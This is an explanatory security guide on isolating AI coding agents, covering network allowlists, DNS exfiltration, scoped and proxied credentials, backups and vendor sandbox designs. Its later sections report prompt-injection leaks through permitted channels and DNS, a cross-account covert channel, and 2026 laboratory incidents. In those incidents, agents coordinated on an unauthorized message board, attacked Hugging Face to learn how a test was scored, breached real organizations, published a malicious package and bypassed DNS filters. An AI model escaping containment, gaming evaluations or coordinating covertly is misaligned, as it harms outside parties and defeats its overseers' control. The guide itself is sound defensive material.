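Connecting to a host by name requires looking up its numeric address. The domain name system (DNS) does this by passing the query from server to server until it reaches one that has the address. An attacker can run that server for their own domain, so a query for a name that contains stolen data can carry the data to them even if a firewall blocks every ordinary connection.

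*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) tested a deliberately corrupted model in a sandbox whose firewall blocked everything except name lookups. Data got out in five of six test formats. After the researchers restricted lookups to an approved list of names, no data got out. The lookup server logged the blocked lookups, so a security team could find them.

A well-built domain proxy largely avoids this problem because it checks the name and then looks up the address itself, so the sandboxed program doesn't need access to DNS. Setups that only block connections to unlisted servers must restrict DNS lookups separately. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a summary of NVIDIA's advice, includes limits on DNS lookups in its default block on outgoing traffic.

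Whoever controls an allowed domain can also point it at an address on the developer's internal network. Codex therefore blocks names that resolve to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist. The address a name resolves to can change between the check and the connection, so OpenAI advises adding a firewall at a lower level if hostile DNS is a concern.

### What vendors allow by default

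The table gives the defaults in the vendors' 2026 documentation. The last column lists traffic that the network limit doesn't cover.

| Product | Default for the agent's commands | What users can change | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the developer's machine | No network | Approve a command, or allow domains through the proxy | Web search, MCP servers, commands that run outside the sandbox |
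| Codex cloud | No network after set-up | Allow chosen domains, the preset list or everything; limit methods to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | Set-up scripts |
| Claude Code's local sandbox | No domains; a prompt for each new one | Allow or deny domains, or supply another proxy | Built-in web tool, MCP servers, commands that run outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code cloud | Anthropic's default list | Choose no access, a custom list or full access | GitHub traffic, MCP connectors, hosts for which the user has stored a network secret |
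| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of package sources | Add domains or paths, or turn the firewall off | MCP servers and set-up steps |

The "No access" setting in Claude Code's cloud still allows some network traffic. Traffic to MCP connectors goes through Anthropic's servers, so the session's allowlist doesn't apply to it. A user who wants to block it has to turn the connectors off.

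OpenAI's policy for its own staff falls between an open network and a fixed list, because unlisted domains are allowed with approval. The sample configuration that OpenAI published in May 2026 lets Codex reach OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login server without asking. It also blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text, so nobody can approve that domain by mistake. OpenAI logs the proxy's decisions and uses them to investigate security alerts. The logs leave out full web addresses, which protects private information but can make it harder to work out what a program sent.

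GitHub acknowledges that its firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, works only inside GitHub's own build environment and may not stop sophisticated attacks. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. A reviewer can then see that the agent tried to contact an unexpected server, which the code alone might not reveal.

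Since April 2026, organizations have been able to configure this firewall for all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). By default, each repository still has its own settings, including whether the firewall is on. A company that depends on the firewall should lock that setting and prevent repository administrators from adding their own entries.

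### What network limits cost

Package installation is the most common problem. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, users reported that JavaScript projects failed because parts of the installation needed the network after access had ended. One user worked around this by skipping the packages' installation scripts, which also avoids running some third-party code but can leave a package incomplete. In *Codex internet access not working*, tests failed even though internet access was on, and someone replied that the program had to be configured to use the proxy.

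Some failures come from the proxy's stricter rules. Anthropic says that Bun, a JavaScript tool, has trouble downloading packages through Anthropic's cloud proxy. The GitHub proxy also refuses source archives from repositories that aren't attached to the session, even public ones, so a project that depends on such an archive needs another source for it. Codex's block on private addresses can stop it from reaching a company's internal registry. The developer must then allow the registry's exact IP address or allow private addresses more broadly.

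Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, with and without a policy that combined a domain allowlist, read-only files outside a small workspace and no administrator rights. Under the policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks could not be solved without breaking the policy.

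Much of that loss probably didn't come from the network limit. The researchers also tested a policy that removed only administrator rights and left the network open, and published detailed results for two models:

| Model and harness | No limits | No administrator rights | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex: success | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex: cost of all tasks | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
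| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build: success | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build: cost of all tasks | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

Adding the network and file limits barely changed either model's success rate, but it made Grok 4.5 about 50% more expensive to run. With three runs per task, small differences may be due to chance. The agents received no description of the policy and discovered each limit only when a command failed. Many ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution instead of stopping early. Cursor's experience with its sandbox suggests that naming the restriction in the error message would reduce this waste.

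Each missing domain causes a failed run, which gives developers a reason to add broad entries. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error" and offers its preset to simplify the job. A developer whose build fails on one storage address may allow the provider's entire domain to avoid another failure. In Claude Code, a developer who answers a prompt in a hurry can allow a domain permanently. Lists for particular programming languages are a reasonable compromise. For instance, GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers a separate product for automated workflows, lets a project allow the sources for Node packages without those for Python.

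### An allowlist for the web shop

Suppose the company runs its own code-hosting server at `git.shop.example`, and the date library has its documentation at `docs.datelib.example`. The proxy checks only host names, and the harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox. A short list covers the task:

| Entry | What the task needs | What else the entry admits |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Download the date library | Downloads of any other public package, including malicious ones; uploads to any npm account whose key the code has |
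| `docs.datelib.example` | Read the documentation | Planted instructions in the pages; data sent to the site's owner |
| `git.shop.example` | Push the branch | Changes to every branch and repository that the available key can write to |

The live database isn't on the allowlist, so a test with the wrong database address fails to connect instead of changing customers' orders. The developer should also leave out `*.amazonaws.com`, even if the library's installer downloads a file from Amazon's storage, because that entry would also allow connections to every other Amazon customer's storage. The developer can instead allow the exact host for that file or install the library beforehand.

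If the shop keeps its code on GitHub, the third entry becomes `github.com`, which is a much wider permission because anyone can open an account there and receive an upload, while outsiders normally have no account on a company's own server. If the harness itself runs in the container, the list must also include the model provider's server.

The developer can shorten the list by moving some network tasks out of the agent's run. The set-up phase can install the date library if the developer has already chosen it, and the developer can push the finished branch after reading the changes. The agent then needs only the documentation site, or no network at all if the documentation comes with the package. This works well for a nightly run, where nobody is present to answer a prompt about a new domain. In an interactive session, where the agent may find that it needs another package, it is more practical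 to keep a short list and have the agent prompt the developer about new domains.

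## Narrow credentials and ways to undo damage

Once the web shop's allowlist includes the code-hosting server, the agent's key determines what it can do there. The kernel and a simple proxy treat a push like any other permitted connection. The server carries out a request with a valid key whether the request adds a branch or overwrites one. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that limits on system calls can't establish who authorized an agent that presents valid credentials.

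A stricter proxy can limit what an agent does with a key. In NVIDIA's tutorial *github sandbox*, the user gives Claude Code a GitHub token and asks it to push a script. The push fails because the sandbox's proxy allows only read requests to GitHub. But the user pasted the token into the conversation, and anyone who obtained it from there could use its full rights from another computer. A scoped credential, which works only for named resources and actions and for a limited time, is safer because the service enforces those limits wherever the request comes from.

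### The rights needed to open a pull request

A credential's scope consists of the resources it gives access to, the actions it permits, the environment it works in (such as staging or production) and its lifetime. Suppose the web shop's code is on GitHub, and the agent has to push a branch and open a pull request. The developer can create either an older "classic" token or a fine-grained token, which GitHub (2022) introduced with more than 50 separate permissions. For command-line work with a classic token, GitHub's *managing your personal access tokens* tells users to select the `repo` scope.

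| Dimension | Fine-grained token for this task | Classic token with the `repo` scope |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The shop's repository, plus read access to public ones | Every repository the developer can access |
| Action | Read and write code and pull requests | The same, plus webhooks and collaborators where the developer has those rights |
| Environment | No permission to create deployments | Can create deployments, which may start a release to production |
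| Lifetime | 30 days by default in GitHub's template links | Unlimited unless the developer sets an expiry date or leaves the token unused for a year |

GitHub offers a template link that fills in the permissions for this task, so creating the narrow token takes little extra work. But the token's permission to write code covers every branch, and only branch protection on the server stops the agent from pushing to the main one.

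A harmless-looking permission can also have large effects. Anthropic's *claude code on the web* warns that some repositories run automation when someone comments on a pull request, and that Claude's replies can trigger it. If that automation deploys infrastructure, Claude can change production just by commenting.

A personal token can't exceed its owner's rights. Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a similar rule for its coding agent, whose user token gets the narrower of the user's rights and the app's scopes. A developer who administers the repository can therefore limit the agent further by giving it a separate account with ordinary write access.

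### A proxy that holds the real key

Even a narrow token can leak if the agent's commands can read it. Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the real GitHub credential outside the virtual machine in which the agent works. A `git push` from the web-shop agent goes through these steps:

1. Before the session, the developer connects a GitHub account. Anthropic stores the credential in encrypted form on its own servers.
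2. Git, inside the virtual machine, has only a limited credential that Anthropic created for its proxy. It sends this credential to the proxy along with the push.
3. The proxy checks the credential and the operation. In the original design, which Anthropic described in October 2025, it also confirmed that the push went only to the branch configured for the session.
4. If the push passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.
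5. GitHub applies its own limits, such as branch protection.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described the proxy as restricting pushes to the session's working branch. By November, Anthropic had dropped the branch check in step 3. A team that relied on the proxy to protect its main branch would have lost that protection without changing any setting.

Hostile code in the session can't steal the GitHub token, but it can send harmful pushes through the proxy while the session lasts. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar arrangement for SSH keys. A program on the host holds the key, and processes in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy the key. The program has no information about which Git operation a signature will authorize, so it prevents theft of the key but doesn't narrow the key's rights.

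The same method works for other services. In Claude Code's cloud, a developer can store a "network secret" for named hosts, and Anthropic's proxy adds it to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Storing the secret also lets the session reach those hosts, even if its network setting would otherwise block them. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, ties each secret to the beginning of a web address, which can be narrower than a whole host. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* shows how to start Claude Code on a developer's own machine with a dummy Anthropic key, which a local proxy replaces with the real one.

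Users can accidentally undo this protection. If a developer puts a GitHub token in the cloud environment's `GH_TOKEN` variable, any command the agent runs can read the token.

### Keys for one job and keys for set-up

If a command has to hold a key itself, the service can issue one that expires soon. GitHub's build service creates a token for each job, and the token stops working when the job ends. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, Cursor's cloud agents can obtain a short-lived signed proof of identity, which cloud providers such as Amazon and Google can check before granting temporary access, so there is no permanent key to steal. The company using the agents sets that identity's permissions with the provider.

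A short-lived token still needs narrow rights, because its expiry mainly prevents misuse after the job. It does little against damage during the job, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

In OpenAI's Codex cloud, secrets exist only during setup, while ordinary environment variables last for the whole task. Setup can therefore use a secret to download a private package, but tests that run later can't use it to log in to a service.

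A set-up script can also leave a copy of a secret behind. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user described writing a GitHub token into Git's global configuration so that private dependencies would download. Because that configuration is a file, the token would remain in the container after OpenAI removed the secret, unless the script deleted the token. Codex caches containers for up to 12 hours, and on Business and Enterprise plans everyone with access to the environment shares the cache. A leftover token could therefore be present in a colleague's task.

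| Arrangement | What the agent's commands can read | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in an environment variable | The key | Use it, or send it to someone who uses it later |
| Short-lived token for one job | The token | Use all its rights until it expires |
| Secret for set-up only | Nothing, if set-up left no copy | Misuse whatever set-up downloaded |
| Proxy that adds the real key | A placeholder or limited credential | Send any request the proxy permits |

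Cursor's "runtime secrets" belong in the first row if they contain long-lived keys. Cursor replaces their values with a placeholder in the chat and in tool results, but commands can still use them as environment variables. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly warns that a secret stored in a secrets manager becomes readable by the agent's code once a program puts it into the agent's environment.

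### Keys the agent finds

An agent can find keys that nobody meant to give it, as happened at PocketOS. Such keys are usually in environment variables, project files or the developer's stored logins.

**Environment variables** reach every command the agent starts unless the harness filters them. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex by default removed variables whose names contained KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. Tools that needed one then failed with an unexplained login error. A name-based filter also misses variables such as `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. Codex's `inherit = "core"` setting is safer because it starts from a small set of basic variables.

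**Project files** such as `.env` can expose keys even without an attack. An agent that reads one while searching the project sends its contents to the model provider (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Secrets Defence*). The simplest remedy is to keep only test values in the project.

Deleting a key from a file doesn't remove it from earlier commits. When Claude Code uploads a local repository to a cloud session, it normally includes the history of every branch. On macOS and Linux it leaves out uncommitted changes to `.env` and key files, but on native Windows it includes uncommitted changes to any file Git tracks. If someone has ever committed a key, the developer should revoke it.

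**Stored logins** include the SSH and cloud keys in the home directory. Some command-line programs can also print a key they have saved. Docker's instructions use GitHub's command-line program to print the developer's token and save it as a Docker secret. An agent with the developer's rights could print the token the same way.

In Claude Code, the `sandbox.credentials` setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading listed files and removes listed environment variables. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert recommends it as a minimum. According to Jiangren, the setting can also mask a credential by giving the command a dummy value, which the proxy replaces with the real one. Blocking the built-in Read tool from the same files requires a separate deny rule.

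### Limits in the service itself

A service can protect its data even from a key with too many rights. The most basic protection is a separate account for production. If the web shop's test systems are in one cloud account and its production systems in another, a key for the test account has no rights in the production account unless someone grants them.

Sometimes the agent needs live data, for instance to find out why one customer's delivery date is wrong. The developer can give it a read-only database role (an account with fixed rights). The database will then reject any deletion, even if the agent has mistaken it for a different database. An agent with read-only access can still leak data, so the role should exclude tables of names and addresses that the task doesn't require.

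Delete protection blocks deletion of a database or disk until someone turns the protection off. It helps only if the agent's key doesn't have permission to turn it off. It also blocks only deletion of the database itself, so a command that empties every table will still run.

With delayed deletion, the service keeps data for a while after a request to delete it. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS, because the founder noticed the deletion quickly. But it would be too short if an agent deleted a disk on Friday evening and nobody noticed until Monday.

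Backups cover the remaining cases, provided that the agent's key can't delete them, overwrite them or shorten the time the service keeps them. It is safest to store them in another account under a different credential. With nightly backups, the shop could lose up to 24 hours of orders, or 12 on average if the damage is equally likely at any time. If the shop keeps only seven nightly copies and someone notices corrupted orders after eight days, every copy contains the corruption. Keeping some weekly or monthly copies as well avoids this. The shop should also practise restoring a backup, because an untested one may turn out to be incomplete.

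### Undoing local changes

On the developer's machine, three kinds of undo cover different losses.

| Method | What it restores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Committed versions of files that Git tracks | Uncommitted edits and ignored files, such as `.env` or a local database |
| Claude Code's checkpoints | Edits made with the agent's own editing tools | Changes and deletions by shell commands |
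| Disk or virtual machine snapshot | All files on that disk at one moment | Later work, other disks and remote services |

A commit just before the agent starts takes seconds and protects the source code from most bad edits. A copy on a remote server protects against the loss of the local repository, if the agent's key can't overwrite the history on the server. A snapshot is the best protection against a shell command that deletes ignored files, but restoring one also discards good work done since.

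Vendors may take snapshots for reasons other than undoing damage. Cursor copies its cloud agents' disks so that the agents can resume without repeating the setup, and deletes a copy after 90 days without use. Users can't delete a copy on demand, so a key that an agent wrote to disk may outlast the conversation.

When a Claude Code cloud session goes idle, Anthropic pauses its virtual machine and saves the files, but may later reclaim the machine. Reopening the session after that restores the conversation in a new machine, but not commands that were still running. Anthropic doesn't promise to restore unpushed files, so the agent should push its branch before a long pause.

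None of these methods can recall a sent email or a leaked key. After a leak, the developer should revoke the key before restoring any data, so that the attacker can't repeat the damage.

### What narrow credentials cost

Many services don't offer scopes this fine, and even GitHub's have gaps. Fine-grained tokens don't work for contributing to public repositories where the user isn't a member, or for reaching several organizations at once. In the GitHub discussion *Fine grained personal access token cannot create pull requests*, a user couldn't open a pull request between two public repositories, even after adding the permission named in the server's reply. An open-source contributor may therefore have to use a classic token or open the pull request themselves, which is safer and takes only a minute.

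Using narrow tokens also means creating and renewing more of them. A developer with 12 repositories and a separate 30-day token for each would renew about 146 tokens a year. GitHub limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens, and an organization can require an administrator to approve each one. For larger automation, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, which can issue short-lived tokens automatically, but someone has to set it up and protect its key.

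Credential proxies can break ordinary tools. Anthropic's GitHub proxy rejects one of GitHub's two APIs, so the common commands `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail, and the agent has to use Claude Code's built-in GitHub tools or `gh api` instead. Secrets can also become available too late. In the Cursor forum thread *Support Secrets in Cloud Agent Environment Setup Script*, a user couldn't install private packages during set-up because the token wasn't available yet, although the agent could install them later. Cursor now documents build secrets for environments built with Docker.

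A team that can't narrow every key at once should start with the ones that can delete production data or publish software, since their misuse is the hardest to reverse.

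## The security record of hosted sandboxes

A hosted sandbox runs the agent's commands on the provider's computers. The user uploads files or connects a repository and gets back an answer, a document or a proposed code change. Guillemot's script couldn't have deleted his home directory from there, because the provider's machine has no access to his disk.

The provider of a hosted sandbox runs code for a huge number of strangers, and some of them will try to reach its internal systems or another customer's files. Users also have to protect the data they upload. If the web shop's developer uploads a spreadsheet of late orders, instructions planted in the date library's documentation could lead the agent to send the customers' names to an attacker. A strong boundary doesn't help against this, in a hosted sandbox or in a local container.

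### How the main products isolate code

The table gives the designs as the vendors describe them.

| Product | Boundary | Network access for the agent's code | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Virtual machine | Off, or an allowlist | Until unused for 20 minutes |
| Claude's API | Container | Off | 30 days from creation |
| Claude apps | Container | Depends on the plan | Limited by Anthropic |
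| Codex cloud | Container | Off after set-up | The task; set-up cached for up to 12 hours |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's build environment | GitHub's hosts and a recommended allowlist | The task |
| Jules, Google's coding agent | Virtual machine | Open | The task; set-up kept as a snapshot |

A customer can't tell from the word "container" alone whether a hosted sandbox shares a kernel with others. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, which covers the tool for programmers who build on OpenAI's models, defines the tool's container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine".

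ChatGPT's code tool is harder to describe because OpenAI has changed it with little notice. In January 2026, Willison found that the container could run shell commands and install public packages, even in a free account (*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*). It still couldn't connect to the internet directly, and the packages came through an internal OpenAI proxy. He found no documentation for any of this. By late August the container could no longer install packages, according to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Willison's later tests. But ChatGPT Work, a newer product for paying subscribers, ran code with internet access. Whether ChatGPT's sandbox is offline therefore depends on the product and the date.

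Network access for Claude's code execution also varies. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the API version has no internet access, so Claude can use only the libraries already installed. In the apps, Free, Pro and Max users can reach approved package sources by default, while new Enterprise organizations cannot. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists both defaults for Team plans, so a Team owner would have to check the setting to know which applies.

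Anthropic warns that when network access is on, hidden instructions in a file or website could trick Claude into leaking data from the conversation or connected services. It advises users to watch Claude work and stop it if something looks wrong. This is weak protection, because few testers refused a clearly dangerous command even when a prompt displayed it. Anthropic also claims that turning the network off "eliminates this risk entirely", but it notes that MCP integrations can still communicate, so the claim holds only for users without them.

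### Lifetime and reuse

A short container lifetime limits how long a hijacked agent can keep working and how much data accumulates. OpenAI discards the data in an expired API container and can't recover it. Anthropic's API containers last much longer, and an application can reuse one for 30 days. Unless the application asks for an earlier container, each request gets a new one.

Application developers are responsible for part of the isolation. Suppose a company builds a spreadsheet assistant on Claude's API and reuses one container for all its customers. Anthropic's boundary around that container would still work, but Claude could read one customer's files while answering another. To prevent this, the company has to keep a separate container for each customer.

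Jules starts each task in a fresh virtual machine, but according to Google's *Environment setup*, it saves a snapshot after a successful test of the set-up script and reuses that snapshot for later tasks in the same repository. If the script installed a malicious package, every later task would start with it installed until someone rebuilt the snapshot.

Google's descriptions of Jules are also hard to reconcile. *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* claims that the user's data "stays isolated within the execution environment". But the *FAQ* says that the virtual machine has internet access, and it advises users to treat it like any public or shared computer and not to commit secrets to the repository. The FAQ's description is the safer one to follow.

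### Limits on what comes back

GitHub restricts its agent's output more than the other vendors appear to, based on their documentation. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that the agent can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. Automated build jobs don't run on its changes until someone with write access approves them. The person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request.

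Without the approval step, the web shop's build server might run the agent's test script before a colleague has read it. The step works only if the person who approves the jobs reads the changes first.

Companies also have to configure each GitHub product separately. Copilot code review has its own firewall settings, so tightening the coding agent's firewall doesn't affect code review. In both firewalls, an entry for a domain also allows all its subdomains, while an entry for a URL can limit access to one folder.

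Companies that don't want their code on Anthropic's machines can run some Claude Code cloud sessions on their own machines. They then control the machines and the network boundary, but they have to provide the Git credentials, unless they opt in to Anthropic's GitHub proxy, and they can't use Anthropic's network secrets.

### Reading files and gaining root

The mildest findings come from people exploring sandboxes they were allowed to use. In *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (2024), Marco Figueroa of Mozilla's bug bounty program 0Din listed the folders in ChatGPT's container, ran his own scripts there and retrieved some of ChatGPT's instructions. Under OpenAI's bug bounty rules, running code inside the sandbox is an intended feature.

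The same kind of access can reveal more if the provider has left something valuable in the sandbox. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code (at least some part)* (2025) describes how Roni Carta and colleagues downloaded a large program from the sandbox behind Google's Gemini. The program contained internal Google source code and confidential definitions that an automated build step had added by mistake. The researchers never left the sandbox, so better isolation would not have prevented the leak.

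*How we Rooted Copilot* (2025) describes how Eye Security, a Dutch security company, gained root, the administrator account, inside the container where Microsoft's Copilot ran Python. A start-up program running as root had executed a file that an ordinary user could supply. Root access can help an attacker escape a container, but Eye Security found no way out and no other use for the access. Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated its severity as moderate.

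### Sending data out

An attacker can steal a user's data without breaking out of the sandbox. *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that planted instructions could make Claude save data from a user's earlier chats to a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload looked like permitted traffic because Claude's network allowlist included Anthropic's own server. The attack on Claude Cowork a few months later used the same kind of upload.

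Anthropic first rejected the report as outside its bug bounty program, then said that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. Its documentation had already warned that Claude could leak data, which may explain the initial rejection. But a warning doesn't make a flaw acceptable, particularly if users have no practical way to spot the upload.

ChatGPT's container blocked direct connections but left a route through DNS lookups. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak later messages and uploaded files. A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured, could do the same without the user pasting anything in.

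In one demonstration described by Check Point, the attacker's server received a patient's identity details and ChatGPT's medical assessment. The researchers could also send commands back through the same route, bypassing the model's safety checks and without the commands appearing in the chat. The flaw was therefore more serious than a leak of one message, although the commands still ran inside the container.

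OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the problem maliciously. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, an earlier look inside the container, had found that name lookups didn't work. Either OpenAI opened the route later, or a simple test wasn't enough to find it.

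Willison's tests in January also show how hard it is to rule out such leaks by experiment. He checked whether ChatGPT's download tool could be used to leak private data in a web address. The tool refused addresses that had not already appeared in the conversation, and a filter on another tool blocked his longer attempt. He thought the design was probably safe but wanted a security researcher to attack it more aggressively. The DNS route didn't depend on either tool, so these tests could not rule it out.

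| Finding | What the researchers reached | Other customers' sandboxes exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Files and instructions in the container | No | Intended feature |
| Gemini, 2025 | Internal source code and definitions | No | Treated the confidential definitions as a leak |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2025 | Root in the container | No | Moderate flaw, fixed |
| Claude, 2025 | The targeted user's data | No | Rejected at first, then accepted as in scope |
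| ChatGPT's DNS route, 2026 | The targeted user's messages and files; commands in the container | No | Fixed after OpenAI found it internally |

A later finding does concern the separation between customers. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published by Check Point Research on 8 September 2026, reports a covert command channel between ChatGPT accounts that led to a data leak. A covert channel normally needs a program at each end, so an attacker would probably have to get instructions into the victim's session first. The flaw is still more serious than the other cases, because hosted sandboxes are supposed to keep accounts apart even if code in both accounts cooperates.

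OpenAI's optional *Lockdown Mode* gives users more protection against leaks in exchange for fewer features. It limits outgoing requests and many tools that connect to the web or outside services. This addresses the danger more directly than watching the chat for suspicious behavior, but it helps only the accounts that turn it on.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

AI companies also use sandboxes to train and test their own models. In some tests, they instruct a model to attack computer systems to measure how dangerous its hacking skills are. If the sandbox has a gap, the model may attack a real system instead of an imitation.

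In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Its containment had failed, and its monitoring didn't make up for that in time.

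METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behavior on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

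The agents used the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, because they were trying to do well on a task. That motive is closer to overeagerness than to hostility, though the distinction made little difference to Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

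Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three real organizations because tests were misconfigured, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and it ran on 15 systems. An agent that can upload to a public registry can therefore spread code to people who have no connection to the test.

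Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted its external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had another security problem involving DNS on 20 September. An agent in a training run bypassed the filter on DNS lookups and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, so the September incident may not have been the only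 reason.

These models were more capable than most, and some were working on tasks that called for hacking, so a developer who asks an agent to fix a date calculation is unlikely to see anything similar. The incidents matter more as evidence of how well people configure sandboxes. OpenAI and Anthropic have specialist security teams and knew that their models could attack computers, yet both left or missed ways out of their sandboxes.

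### How often the isolation itself failed

Together, the six product findings and the three main laboratory cases (Hugging Face, Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the September training run) make nine. They divide evenly:

- **The activity stayed inside the sandbox** in the ChatGPT case of 2024, the Gemini case and the Copilot case.
- **The data or the agent left through a permitted channel or a configuration gap** in the Claude upload, the first ChatGPT DNS leak and Anthropic's tests.
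- **A limit that was supposed to hold failed** in the September training run, the link between ChatGPT accounts and the Hugging Face attack.

Even in the last group, the failure wasn't necessarily an escape to the host. The September agent got past a network filter, which doesn't require breaking out of a container or virtual machine. None of the first five product findings reached the provider's host either, and a microVM or gVisor would not have prevented the Claude upload.

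Nine cases are too few to estimate how often hosted sandboxes fail, and vendors can fix flaws they find themselves without disclosing them. OpenAI had found the DNS leak before Check Point reported it, and users might never have heard of it without Check Point's report. Customers can't inspect the provider's host for such flaws as they could their own machines.

Customers can control the network setting and the data they provide. Cursor, for example, tells users of its cloud agents to allow the exact storage address that receives screenshots and logs, not all of Amazon's storage in that region. For the web shop, the developer can keep the network off after set-up, disconnect services the task doesn't need and upload invented orders, which protect the shop's real customers even if the sandbox has an undiscovered leak.
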